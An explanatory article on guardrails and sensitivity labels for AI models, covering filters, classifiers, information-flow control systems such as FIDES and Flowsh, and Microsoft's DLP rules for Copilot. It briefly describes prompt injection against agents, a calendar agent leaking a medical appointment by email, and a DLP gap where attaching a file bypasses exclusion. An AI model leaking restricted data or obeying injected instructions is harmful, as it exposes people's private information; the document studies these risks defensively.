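# Policy tags and guardrails for language model outputs: rule filters, learned classifiers and logged enforcement

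## What an output guardrail does

An output guardrail is a check outside a language model that can pass, change or block the model's answer before it reaches the user. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write by choosing one likely fragment of text after another, and nobody can predict exactly what they will produce. Companies connect them to internal mail, contracts and personnel files so that staff and customers can ask questions about those records in ordinary language. Some of the answers would reveal a colleague's salary or repeat a slur from an old complaint. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, uses guardrails to stop such answers.

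Engineers also test answers with evaluators, which are different from guardrails. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a page on the engineering blog hamel.dev, separates the two by timing: guardrails act before anyone reads the answer, typically within a few milliseconds, while evaluators run later, feed dashboards and don't change the original answer. Simple rules can run that fast, but some commercial guardrails now call a second language model while handling the request, which takes longer.

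### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a purchasing manager asks the company's assistant what the firm agreed with a supplier about late deliveries. The contract wasn't in the model's training data, so the assistant first searches the company's files and combines what it finds with the question to form the prompt. Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way, and Microsoft calls this step grounding. Say the search finds the contract, an email thread containing a supplier employee's private phone number, and a board memo about dropping the supplier. The model drafts an answer from the prompt, then the assistant checks the draft and shows the manager what passes. According to Microsoft, this stage in Copilot includes "responsible AI checks" and security, compliance and privacy reviews, and the program that coordinates the steps logs the exchange for audit.

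A control can act at four points on this path, and the earliest is before documents reach the model. If the manager has no right to the board memo, the assistant can leave it out of the prompt, so the model has nothing to leak. Copilot fetches only data that the user can already open. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) builds its design on the same idea. Its assistant, which was tested on invented clinic records, reaches the document store only through a component that withholds whatever the requester is not allowed to see. The paper claims only that this component controls what the model receives. A model can still repeat something from earlier in the conversation or make something up.

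A guardrail can also check the prompt. This check can catch a jailbreak, a message worded to get round the model's training, or remove personal data before the model processes it. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service that runs all the configured checks on the input in parallel. If any check finds a violation, the service sends the user a preset message and discards the model's work.

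The draft comes next, and the phone number would appear there. Only a check on the draft can catch text that the model invented, because that text did not exist at the earlier points.

The delivered text needs separate treatment because most assistants stream their answers, showing the first sentences while the model is still writing the rest. If the guardrail checked only the complete draft, the user would already have seen part of it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail holds back one or more chunks of text until it has scanned them. The user waits a little longer, but AWS rates this mode as more accurate.

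Assistants that can use tools, for instance to send an email or query a database, also need checks on the instructions the model sends to a tool and on what the tool returns. Microsoft supports both for agents on its Foundry platform, along with checks on user input and final output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* calls these tool checks "execution rails" and uses "retrieval rails" for checks on retrieved documents before they reach the model.

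### Guardrails and training

Developers also train models to refuse. They show a model many requests with good and bad replies and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it refuses more often where they want it to. This makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got more than one type of reply across the twenty runs. With the temperature at zero, 5–12% still did, though some of that variation came from the sorting model. Replies varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at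 all for requests about self-harm.

These models are small, and the largest commercial ones may well be more consistent. But an operator who has promised a regulator that certain text will never leave the company cannot rely on a model that only usually withholds it.

Operators also want a part of the system that they can change themselves. A company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it, and retraining would be a slow way to respond to a new confidentiality clause. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) observes that users, organisations and regulatory contexts increasingly set the policy at the moment of use, so the guardrail has to adapt without retraining. Training is still useful alongside a guardrail. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a company that uses both, and the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of the field chaired by the computer scientist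 Yoshua Bengio, finds that developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage if any one fails.

### Policies, labels and the parts that apply them

A policy is the written rule that forbids certain outputs, to certain people or in certain circumstances. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) simplifies this idea for its proofs. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden texts, with every other text permitted, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and returns "block" or "pass". Real policies start out much vaguer. For example, "Do not reveal acquisition plans" doesn't define a set of forbidden texts until someone decides whether a hint counts, and that decision affects which kind of check can enforce the rule.

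A sensitivity label is metadata on a document, field or message that indicates how restricted its content is, such as "Confidential" on the board memo. A policy tag is a label on data, a request or an application that determines which policies apply. For example, requests from the public website might carry one tag and requests from the legal department another.

A gate permits or denies access based on labels and identities, not content. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built takes three inputs about the requester (their role, the context in which that role holds, and the people whose records they are assigned to) and three about the document (its permitted roles, sensitivity tier and subject). It denies access unless every check succeeds. Rephrasing a question cannot widen access because the gate does not take the question's wording as input.

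A gate cannot detect the phone number in an email that the manager is entitled to read, so a check on content is needed. Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables*, part of the manual for a commercial data platform, makes the same distinction. Grants determine whether a caller may use an AI service, and service policies examine the content of each request and response.

The simplest content check is a deterministic filter, which applies fixed rules such as patterns, checksums or word lists. It would find the phone number by its format. A learned classifier is a model trained to score text for policy violations, and the operator chooses a cut-off that turns the score into a verdict. OpenAI notes that a classifier is never given the written policy. It learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

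A model judge is a general language model that receives the policy and the text in its prompt and assesses whether the text breaks the policy. Operators can change the policy by editing the prompt. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss-safeguard models for this task, but says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them, and that they need a lot of time and computing power.

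### What a guardrail can decide

Products differ in their vocabulary, but the decisions come down to a handful:

- Allow. The answer goes to the user unmodified.
- Block. A preset message replaces the answer. Databricks delivers this message as an ordinary turn in the conversation instead of an error, because some chat programs resend the full history with every new question and would otherwise trigger the same block again and again.
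- Mask. The guardrail replaces the forbidden part with a placeholder and lets the rest through. AWS uses tags such as [NAME-1], so the manager could read the email thread with a tag where the phone number stood.
- Ask a person. Databricks can pause a tool call until the user approves it. On a plain model, which has no means of asking, the same decision turns into a block.
- Warn. The answer goes through with a mark on it. Microsoft has an "annotate" action that flags a risk without blocking, and the application can do what it likes with the flag.

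hamel.dev adds a further option, which is to have the model write the answer again.

The operator must also decide what happens when the check fails. Databricks fails closed, treating an error or a timeout as a denial, so a faulty policy blocks harmless traffic. A guardrail that fails open lets the answer through unchecked. To find problems before they affect users, an operator can run a policy in log mode, which records the policy's decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode and recommends it for studying wrong decisions before enforcement.

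### Repeatable and correct

A deterministic guardrail always gives the same input the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. Thornton and colleagues ran their gate on all 2,520 pairings of 24 requesters with 105 invented documents, and it reproduced the written policy every time. If someone had mislabeled a document, the gate would have enforced the wrong rule just as reliably. Likewise, a filter whose word list includes a harmless word will flag that word every time. Repeatability does make errors easier to fix, because a wrong decision can be traced to one rule or label that a person can edit.

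A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran several judges ten times on the same inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% across the tests. The judges were comparing pairs of chatbot answers, not applying a safety policy, so the figures do not carry over directly to guardrails, but they show that operators need to measure the consistency of the judge they use.

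Vendor updates are another source of drift. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a text that passes in March can fail in April even if the customer has changed nothing. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a permitted output that the guardrail blocks or changes. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes an example from a forensic engineering firm. The firm had built an assistant to search its case files, but searches for forklift accidents kept failing because factual descriptions of injuries triggered a violence filter, which the firm had set to "Low". A Microsoft moderator replied that this was expected behaviour and that ordinary customers could not turn the filter off. The "Low" setting may not have helped. Microsoft's documentation says it flags everything of low severity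 and above, which should make it the strictest level, but also calls it the least restrictive.

A false negative is a forbidden output that the guardrail lets through. Users rarely complain about these. The counts below are invented and describe a guardrail that has checked 1,000 answers.

| | Forbidden by the policy | Permitted by the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 40 | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
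| Passed | 10 (false negatives) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked outputs that were forbidden, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the guardrail blocked, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The overall share of correct verdicts is 97%, but this is a poor measure because a guardrail that passed everything would score 95%.

Precision also depends on how rare forbidden answers are. If only 5 answers in 1,000 broke the policy and the guardrail erred at the same rates, it would catch 4 of them and wrongly block about 21 others, so precision would drop to 16%.

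A guard can reach 100% recall by blocking every answer, or avoid all false positives by passing every answer. Amer and colleagues prove that, if the model can produce any text, a guard can avoid both kinds of error exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. That algorithm could serve as the guard, and any perfect guard is itself such an algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, the policy is undecidable, and every guard for it errs on infinitely many texts. If a guard erred on only finitely many, correcting its answers for those texts would produce an algorithm that decides the policy.

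A program can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no program can correctly decide, for every possible text, whether it makes a false statement of arithmetic or contains code that would do harm when run. The theorem concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't set a minimum error rate for the texts that a company's assistant actually produces.

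## How sensitivity labels are made, read and inherited

A gate that relies on labels can be no better than the labels. A useful label has to record both what the document contains and who may receive it. A single word such as "Confidential", the sort of label that companies using Microsoft's tools put on files, does not separate the two.

In their fictional clinic, Thornton and colleagues label a document's contents separately from who may see it. The contents get one of seven tiers: public, internal, basic identifiers, standard clinical, sensitive clinical (mental health, substance use, HIV, reproductive care), financial and employment. The access list contains job roles, such as Doctor and Nurse, and never names individuals. A person can choose the tier by reading the document. The access list is harder to fill in, because the contents of a blood test result don't determine whether the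 billing office should see it. The policy authority, the paper's term for the person, group or regulation with authority over the records, has to decide that.

The label also has other fields, including the document type, the personal details in the text and a mark for extra-sensitive records. The gate uses some of these fields to explain its decisions, but it doesn't use any of them to decide. To confirm this, the researchers flipped the extra-sensitive mark on all 105 documents, and no decision changed. Marking a document as extra-sensitive therefore doesn't restrict access to it unless someone also shortens the access list.

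### One nurse and one patient record

Suppose a nurse asks the clinic's assistant how a patient is recovering, and the search turns up the patient's discharge summary. Its label gives the tier as standard clinical, the access list as Doctor and Nurse, and the subject as the patient. The gate runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

1. Role. The nurse must have an active role. Hers is Nurse.
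2. Context. The role must be valid where she is using it. Nurse is valid in the medical context, but if she were acting in the administrative context the gate would refuse her here.
3. Access list. Nurse must be on the document's list, and it is.
4. Tier. The gate looks up whether standard clinical records require an assignment, meaning a recorded link between this member of staff and this patient. They do, as do all the tiers except public and internal.
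5. Assignment. The patient must be among those assigned to her. If so, the gate permits the request.

Access is denied by default, so a nurse with no link to this patient would get nothing, even though she passes the first three checks. If our nurse asked for the same patient's mental health assessment, she would fail the access list check, because only doctors in this clinic may receive such assessments.

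Of the 2,520 pairings of requester and document, the gate permitted 259 and refused 2,261. Most of the refusals (1,620) were requests across contexts, such as a personnel manager asking for a lab report. The assignment check blocked another 367, in which the requester had a permitted role but no assignment. A system that checked only roles would have permitted all of these 367 requests.

The gate matched the written policy perfectly. The researchers wrote both, so this is mainly a test of the program, but it means that any wrong decision in the next experiment must come from a label.

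The gate works on whole documents, so a record with both a diagnosis and a billing code goes out complete or not at all. The access decision also comes before the assistant fetches anything, because even the order of search results can reveal something about documents the requester is not allowed to see. The researchers did not test this part of the design.

### Letting a model write the labels

Labelling by hand is slow. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the effort of labelling as a recurring weakness of systems that depend on labels. The obvious shortcut is to have a language model label each document once and let the gate enforce that label.

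Thornton and colleagues tried this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, running one both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of seven configurations. Each model received a document's title, type, subject and full text, along with definitions of the tiers and roles. The instructions were to grant as few roles as possible, and they included rules of thumb, such as that financial records go to billing staff. Each configuration labelled all 105 documents five times. The gate then used the new labels to decide the same 2,520 requests.

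The last column of this table shows how many decisions differed among the five labelling runs. The other columns come from the first run.

| Model | Tier correct | Access list correct | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
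| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were good at assigning tiers, but the documents made this easier. 19 of the 21 document types always had the same tier, so the type alone determined the tier of 90 of the 105 documents. Most of the remaining errors were on records that mixed clinical and financial material. The models did much worse on access lists. The researchers restored the human version of each field in turn and found that the access list had caused every wrong release.

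The 23% for GPT-5.4 looks worse than its effect on security because a single extra or missing role makes a list wrong, and an extra role changes nothing unless someone who holds it also has the right assignment. GPT-5.4 wrongly released only 9 records, but it refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests, which would make the assistant nearly useless for many staff.

The models also erred in different directions. Compared with the policy, Anthropic's models added roles two to four and a half times as often as they left them out, while GPT-5.4-mini left out more than it added. A clinic's choice of labelling model therefore also affects how permissive its policy will be, probably without the clinic knowing it.

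The last column shows that between 13 and 124 access decisions changed between runs, depending on the model, even though the documents and instructions stayed the same. Opus 4.8 wrongly released 34 records in its best run and 57 in its worst. Taking a majority vote over the five runs barely helped. Opus still wrongly released 33 records, and Sonnet 5 wrongly released 66, more than in any of its single runs. More stable labels were not always safer. GPT-5.4-nano changed the fewest decisions, but 9 of its 13 changes involved records that the requester should never have received, whereas none of GPT-5.4's 40 did. Some of the gap between the two companies' models may come from settings, since OpenAI's models ran at temperature zero where possible and Anthropic's ran at their defaults.

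Another test used court rulings, rather than the researchers' own judgements, as the standard. The models had to decide whether HIPAA, the American health privacy law, permitted, prohibited or did not cover each of 214 disclosures of health information from real court cases. GPT-5.4-mini did best, agreeing with the courts on 87.8%. But only 20 of the disclosures were prohibited, and it classified 11 of them as permitted. The test involved no gate or label, so it measures only legal judgement, and 20 cases is a small sample. Still, missing more than half of the violations is a poor result for a model that would write access policies.

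### How far to trust the human labels

The clinic is fictional, and one annotator's labels served as the correct answers. A second annotator might have agreed with the model on some of the "errors". This uncertainty affects the accuracy figures but not the instability, which was measured by comparing a model's runs with each other. Newer models might follow the instructions better, but size did not help here, as GPT-5.4 matched fewer access lists than either of its smaller versions.

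Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, gives a reason to be careful with human labels. A model labelled 600 requests that staff at an invented software company might make, recording which tools each task needed and whether its data was of low, medium or high sensitivity. One expert then relabelled 60 of them independently. The two disagreed about tools in 20 cases, and on review the expert attributed 10 of those to human error, 8 to the model and 2 to real ambiguity. A study that took the human labels as correct would have blamed the model for all 20. (The same expert made the labels and judged the disputes, so this count is not neutral either.)

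The expert and the model agreed on sensitivity only 60% of the time. Most disagreements involved the "medium" label, and the expert's label was upheld in 17 of the 24 disputes. Noyan dropped the sensitivity labels from the evaluation as too subjective.

This looks like the reverse of the clinic result, where sensitivity was easy to label and access was hard, and the definitions probably explain the difference. The clinic's sensitivity tiers are kinds of content, so a payslip is plainly financial, whereas people place the boundaries between low, medium and high differently. Likewise, a labeler can usually work out which tools a task needs from its description, but can't work out who may read a lab report from the report itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared labels for software tools from OpenAI's o1 model with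 labels from humans. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.95 over all the attributes but 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, humans rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead to phishing, but the model rated it low. The paper recommends using the model's labels after human review.

### Turning unclear cases into rules

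Meta has to label millions of data fields, and in June 2026 its engineers described a system that uses a model for the hard cases and is designed to rely on the model less over time. In their example, a field called "age" holds a person's age in one table, where it needs strict protection, and in another holds the number of seconds before a stored copy of a web page expires. Showing the model the code that used the field and where its data came from reliably stopped it from confusing the two meanings, while rewording its instructions did not.

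Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases in a few milliseconds. The other 15% go to a language model, which takes seconds and uses roughly 400 times the computing power. The model gets only a short summary of the evidence for and against each reading of a field, and the system removes any existing privacy label so that the model can't copy it.

When the model's answers form a stable pattern, the system proposes a rule. A candidate rule can start from as few as two examples that mostly agree, but it must then pass a test on human-reviewed labels that weren't used to build it and run for a period in log mode. A person must approve any rule that could change how sensitive data is protected. Meta's engineers describe a broad rule that settled more cases automatically but missed more of one sensitive class. They found the problem during the trial period and narrowed the rule before it went live.

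The engineers also keep the model's own labels out of the reference set. In one case, they tuned the system against the model's earlier answers and the scores went up, but a comparison with the human-reviewed labels showed that the system had drifted away from the policy.

Turning a pattern into a versioned rule deals with the instability that Thornton and colleagues found, at least for the cases that rules cover, because running the labelling again gives the same result. The engineers can also reconstruct an old decision from its stored evidence and rule version without calling the model, and they did so in one review. But Meta's account gives figures for coverage, speed and cost and no error rate for the labels. Its examples are also mostly about what a field contains, which is the part of the clinic's labels that models handled well. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model draft the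 descriptive fields and an accountable person approve the access list, but they have not tested this.

Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool that an assistant uses to tag the data it returns. A tag such as "contains personal information" can be "yes", "no" or "unsure", and an "unsure" can make the system ask the user before it sends the data anywhere.

### What a new text inherits

An assistant's answer is new text, so nobody has labelled it. Doshi and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. A calendar agent, an assistant that can act through tools, moves the meeting and emails the colleague to explain, mentioning the appointment. The agent was allowed to read the calendar entry but the colleague was not, so the email needed the entry's restrictions. It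 would have had them under the rule that Doshi and colleagues propose, which gives derived information the same restrictions as its source, or stricter ones.

Information-flow control, a branch of computer security dating from the 1970s, provides a way to calculate inherited labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper arranges the labels in a lattice, which here means a set of labels with an order and a way of combining any two. The notation a ⊑ b means that b is at least as strict as a, so data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. The join of a and b, written a ⊔ b, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

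With only two labels, public and secret, this is simple. Public ⊑ secret, and a text made from one public and one secret source is secret. A more useful label is the set of people who may read the data. Fewer readers means a stricter label, so the join is the intersection of the sets. If {A, B, C} may read one document and {B, C, D} another, a summary of both has the label

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

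Suppose an agent summarizes two documents, and A has access only to the first while D has access only to the second. Neither may read the summary, because it could contain information from both. Ranked sensitivity levels would not enforce this restriction. If both documents were labeled "Confidential", the summary would be too, and both A and D might receive it. Before the agent sends an email, the system checks that every recipient is in the set of permitted readers.

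The same method can track whether data is "trusted" or "untrusted". This is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Anything the agent writes after reading an untrusted page is also labelled untrusted, and the system can block it from triggering a payment.

The intersection of reader lists can be empty. Suppose the clinic's assistant combines a chart that only doctors and nurses may read with a bill that only billing staff may read. No role is on both lists, so nobody may read the result, even if each sentence in it would be harmless for someone to read.

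Language models mix everything in the prompt, so nobody can yet reliably trace which inputs affect which output, as an engineer often can in an ordinary program. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the output therefore has to take the combined labels of all the inputs. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, follows this rule strictly. It gives combined text the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust of any of its sources, and never drops a source's label just because the model seems not to have used that source.

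### Label creep

Under these rules, labels can rise but never fall. If an agent opens one secret file early in a conversation, the conversation is labeled secret from then on, and the system may block a harmless web search an hour later. Researchers call this label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far label creep spreads when several agents share a job. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a secret label, and used no language model. They measured creep as the share of calls that introduced that label or ran with it. In a star network, where messages pass through a central coordinator, the coordinator picks up labels from everything it relays. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the star had about 5 percentage points more creep than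 an ideal network in which agents talk directly whenever one needs another's results.

Creep fell when there were more agents, since each has its own memory, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and even the ideal network had creep. The simulation included no way to lower a label, and the paper concludes that real systems will need one. In practice, designers have tried keeping the secret out of the conversation, tracking more precisely what the agent touched, and estimating what the model actually used.

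### Keeping data out of the conversation

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, takes the first approach. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the conversation's. If the data's label is stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name. Suppose the user wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague. The main model calls a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variable. The summary goes into a new variable with the combined label, and the main model passes that variable to the messaging tool without reading its contents. The conversation keeps its old label, while the summary still has the stricter one when FIDES checks the recipient.

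Some tasks require the main model to know something about content it hasn't seen. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email asks for a meeting, the main model has to know whether an email does. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no and record that restriction in the label. An operator can then permit a yes or no where free text would be too risky. This is sensible for prompt injection, because an attacker can do little with one bit, but one bit can still reveal a secret, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

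The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every attack that broke those rules. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when there were no attacks.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
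| Ordinary agent, labels and rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, labels and rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The middle row shows the loss from creep, which is largest in banking and chat. FIDES recovered part of that loss everywhere except travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16.

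These figures concern trust more than secrecy. In the tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, never for confidential data, and the researchers left out the yes-or-no answers because few tasks needed them. They also assumed that labels already existed or could be guessed, such as by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The experiment therefore shows that hiding data can limit label creep, but not how well this would work for a company's confidential files.

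### Tracking what a command opened

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that use a shell, the text interface through which programmers run commands. One short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A cautious system might assume that the command could have read anything and give its output the strictest label.

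Flowsh instead runs each command in an isolated space, where an operating system monitor records every file the command opens and a proxy records every website it contacts. The output's label is the join of the labels of those files and websites and the label of the agent's conversation. Flowsh holds any file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows or asks the user if it doesn't. It checks network requests before they leave because it can't recall them. It also stores each label with the file itself, so a secret the agent saves in one conversation is still labeled as secret when a later conversation opens the file.

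The researchers compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task and the sandbox 6.7 times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks, the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. Flowsh completed fewer tasks, 88% against 96% on the office set and 68% against 78% on the programming set, and the agent took 17–34% longer. The approver was simulated and never made a mistake. The researchers leave open whether real people decide better when they get fewer requests.

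Label creep remains a problem. With nobody to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs of the office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data. Some of its labels are still too strict. Flowsh treats opening a file as reading all of it, and if a command writes one file and then opens a secret one, the first file is labeled secret too. It also gives all of GitHub, which hosts millions of people's code, a single label.

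Flowsh also has a confidentiality gap. The policy in these tests allowed a network request if the recipient was a permitted reader or if the agent had read only trusted data. The second condition assumes that a disclosure made without outside influence is probably deliberate. In the calendar example, the model made the mistake without outside influence, so a policy like this would have allowed the email. Kim and colleagues point out that an operator can remove the second condition, though this leads to more approval requests.

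### Guessing what the model used

The remaining approach is to work out which inputs affected an answer and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) does this with a statistical estimate. In an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the label creep, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Nearly all calls that carried out an attack kept the label of the text that caused them.

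That is a useful tradeoff where a missed label would be only a nuisance, but it gives up the guarantee that made labels attractive. Costa and colleagues describe a more cautious variant from earlier work, which identifies the inputs that matter and then has the model write a new answer from those alone. The new answer can take a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without access to the other documents.

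## How a label keeps material out of an answer

A sensitivity label on a document can keep the document's text away from the model, and a tag on a request, team or application can select which checks run. In both cases, a program has to read the label or tag at the right moment.

### Microsoft's rule for Copilot

Microsoft offers the first kind of control through data loss prevention (DLP), part of Purview, its set of tools for protecting company data. Companies mostly use DLP to stop staff from sending confidential material outside the company. In 2025 Microsoft extended it to Copilot, so that a company could also keep a file away from its own assistant.

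A rule's condition is that a file or email carries one of the labels the company has chosen, and its action is "Prevent Copilot from processing content". Microsoft illustrates this with Contoso, an invented company that uses the labels Highly Confidential, Confidential, Internal, Public and Personal. Contoso's rule covers Highly Confidential and Personal, so Copilot leaves items with those labels out of its summaries but can still use the rest.

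The rule applies in addition to the user's own permissions and doesn't change them. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can open a library of board papers because someone added a project group to it three years ago. Without a rule, Copilot will summarise the papers for the analyst. A rule stops Copilot from using them, but the analyst can still read them. The label here determines whether the assistant may process the file at all, whereas in the fictional clinic it helped determine who could receive a record.

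Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) describes an early test. The author wrote three documents about cryptocurrency regulation in Iceland, each mentioning a made-up regulation, and Copilot found all three. After the author gave two of them labels covered by the data loss prevention rule, Copilot found only one. The article does not present this as a full test, but the preview version kept no audit records, so there was no other way to see the rule working.

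Keeping a document out also means that nobody has to work out what label the answer should inherit from it. Copilot doesn't produce its own labels. According to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, text that Copilot writes in Word or Excel takes the label already on the file, and in Outlook the user can choose a label when sending the message.

### What the user sees

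In the Iceland test, the user saw no sign that anything was missing. By February 2026 this had changed. In the same blog's test with an email labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Since July 2026, Copilot has shown one standard message when a DLP policy restricts content, in place of several different ones (Microsoft, 2026). The message attributes the restriction to the organisation's policy, so that users don't mistake it for a fault. It can also include a link, and *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that companies can now link to their own guidance.

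The message reveals that something relevant exists, but this gives away little because the rule only affects items that the user could open anyway. Showing no message seems worse, since the user might mistake an answer based on half the relevant files for a complete one.

### What the rule misses

Copilot doesn't use the text of an excluded item, but the item can still appear among the citations under an answer, where a title such as "Closure of the Leeds office" would be visible. This may be a design choice more than a technical limit. A newer rule, still in preview in June 2026, excludes emails from senders outside the company as a defence against prompt injection, and Microsoft says the rule also removes those emails from the citations.

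Uploads are a larger gap. DLP checks only the words a user types into a prompt, so someone who finds that Copilot won't use a labelled file may be able to get a summary by attaching it. Hoitingh (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* on 1 December that uploaded and linked files will remain unscanned until Microsoft releases a preview it has announced. Most features announced at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, are due to enter preview in January 2027.

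The rule also covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 and does not cover calendar invites, though their agendas can be just as sensitive. It works by matching labels, so it does not keep an unlabelled confidential file out of an answer.

Microsoft says changes take up to four hours to reach Copilot. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) describes longer delays with two other new DLP policies, one that keeps external email out of Copilot and one that blocks file sharing with particular people or domains. Both took days to start working, although the Purview portal reported that synchronisation was complete. The label rule may well be faster, but a company should not treat the portal's status message as proof that a rule is working. Word, Excel and PowerPoint add a smaller delay because they apply the rule when a file opens. If someone labels a file while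 it is open, the rule takes effect the next time it is opened.

Microsoft has been closing a gap in the rule, which used to cover only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, its online storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that a component called AugLoop looked up each file's label using the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Labels travel with files, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) points out. The laptop copy therefore had its label, but AugLoop couldn't read it. Microsoft changed the Office programs so that they pass the label to AugLoop directly.

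The position at the end of 2026 is as follows.

| Gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Excluded items still appear in citations | Open; Bertram still listed it in October |
| Files attached to a prompt | Open; Microsoft has announced a preview of scanning |
| Emails sent before 2025 | Probably open; in Microsoft's documentation in June |
| Calendar invites | Probably open; in Microsoft's documentation in June |
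| Up to four hours for a change to take effect | Probably open; in Microsoft's documentation in June |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files outside SharePoint and OneDrive | Probably closed; Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by the end of June |
| Sensitive items without a label | Open; a control for Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, is planned for January 2027 |

The date in the last row comes from Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). That control would rely on an earlier classification of the file or email instead of a label. It would help with files that staff forgot to label, but a file that the classification missed would still get through.

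### The failure of early 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using emails that their rules should have excluded. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in the advisory that let Copilot pick up items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidentiality labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected.

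On 10 February Microsoft said it was rolling out a fix. It promised another update for 24 February and expected to have finished by then. CPO Magazine dates the first public report of the problem, by the technology site Bleeping Computer, to 18 February. BBC News' *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* added that a support site for health service staff in England had carried Microsoft's notice, part of which implied that the health service was affected.

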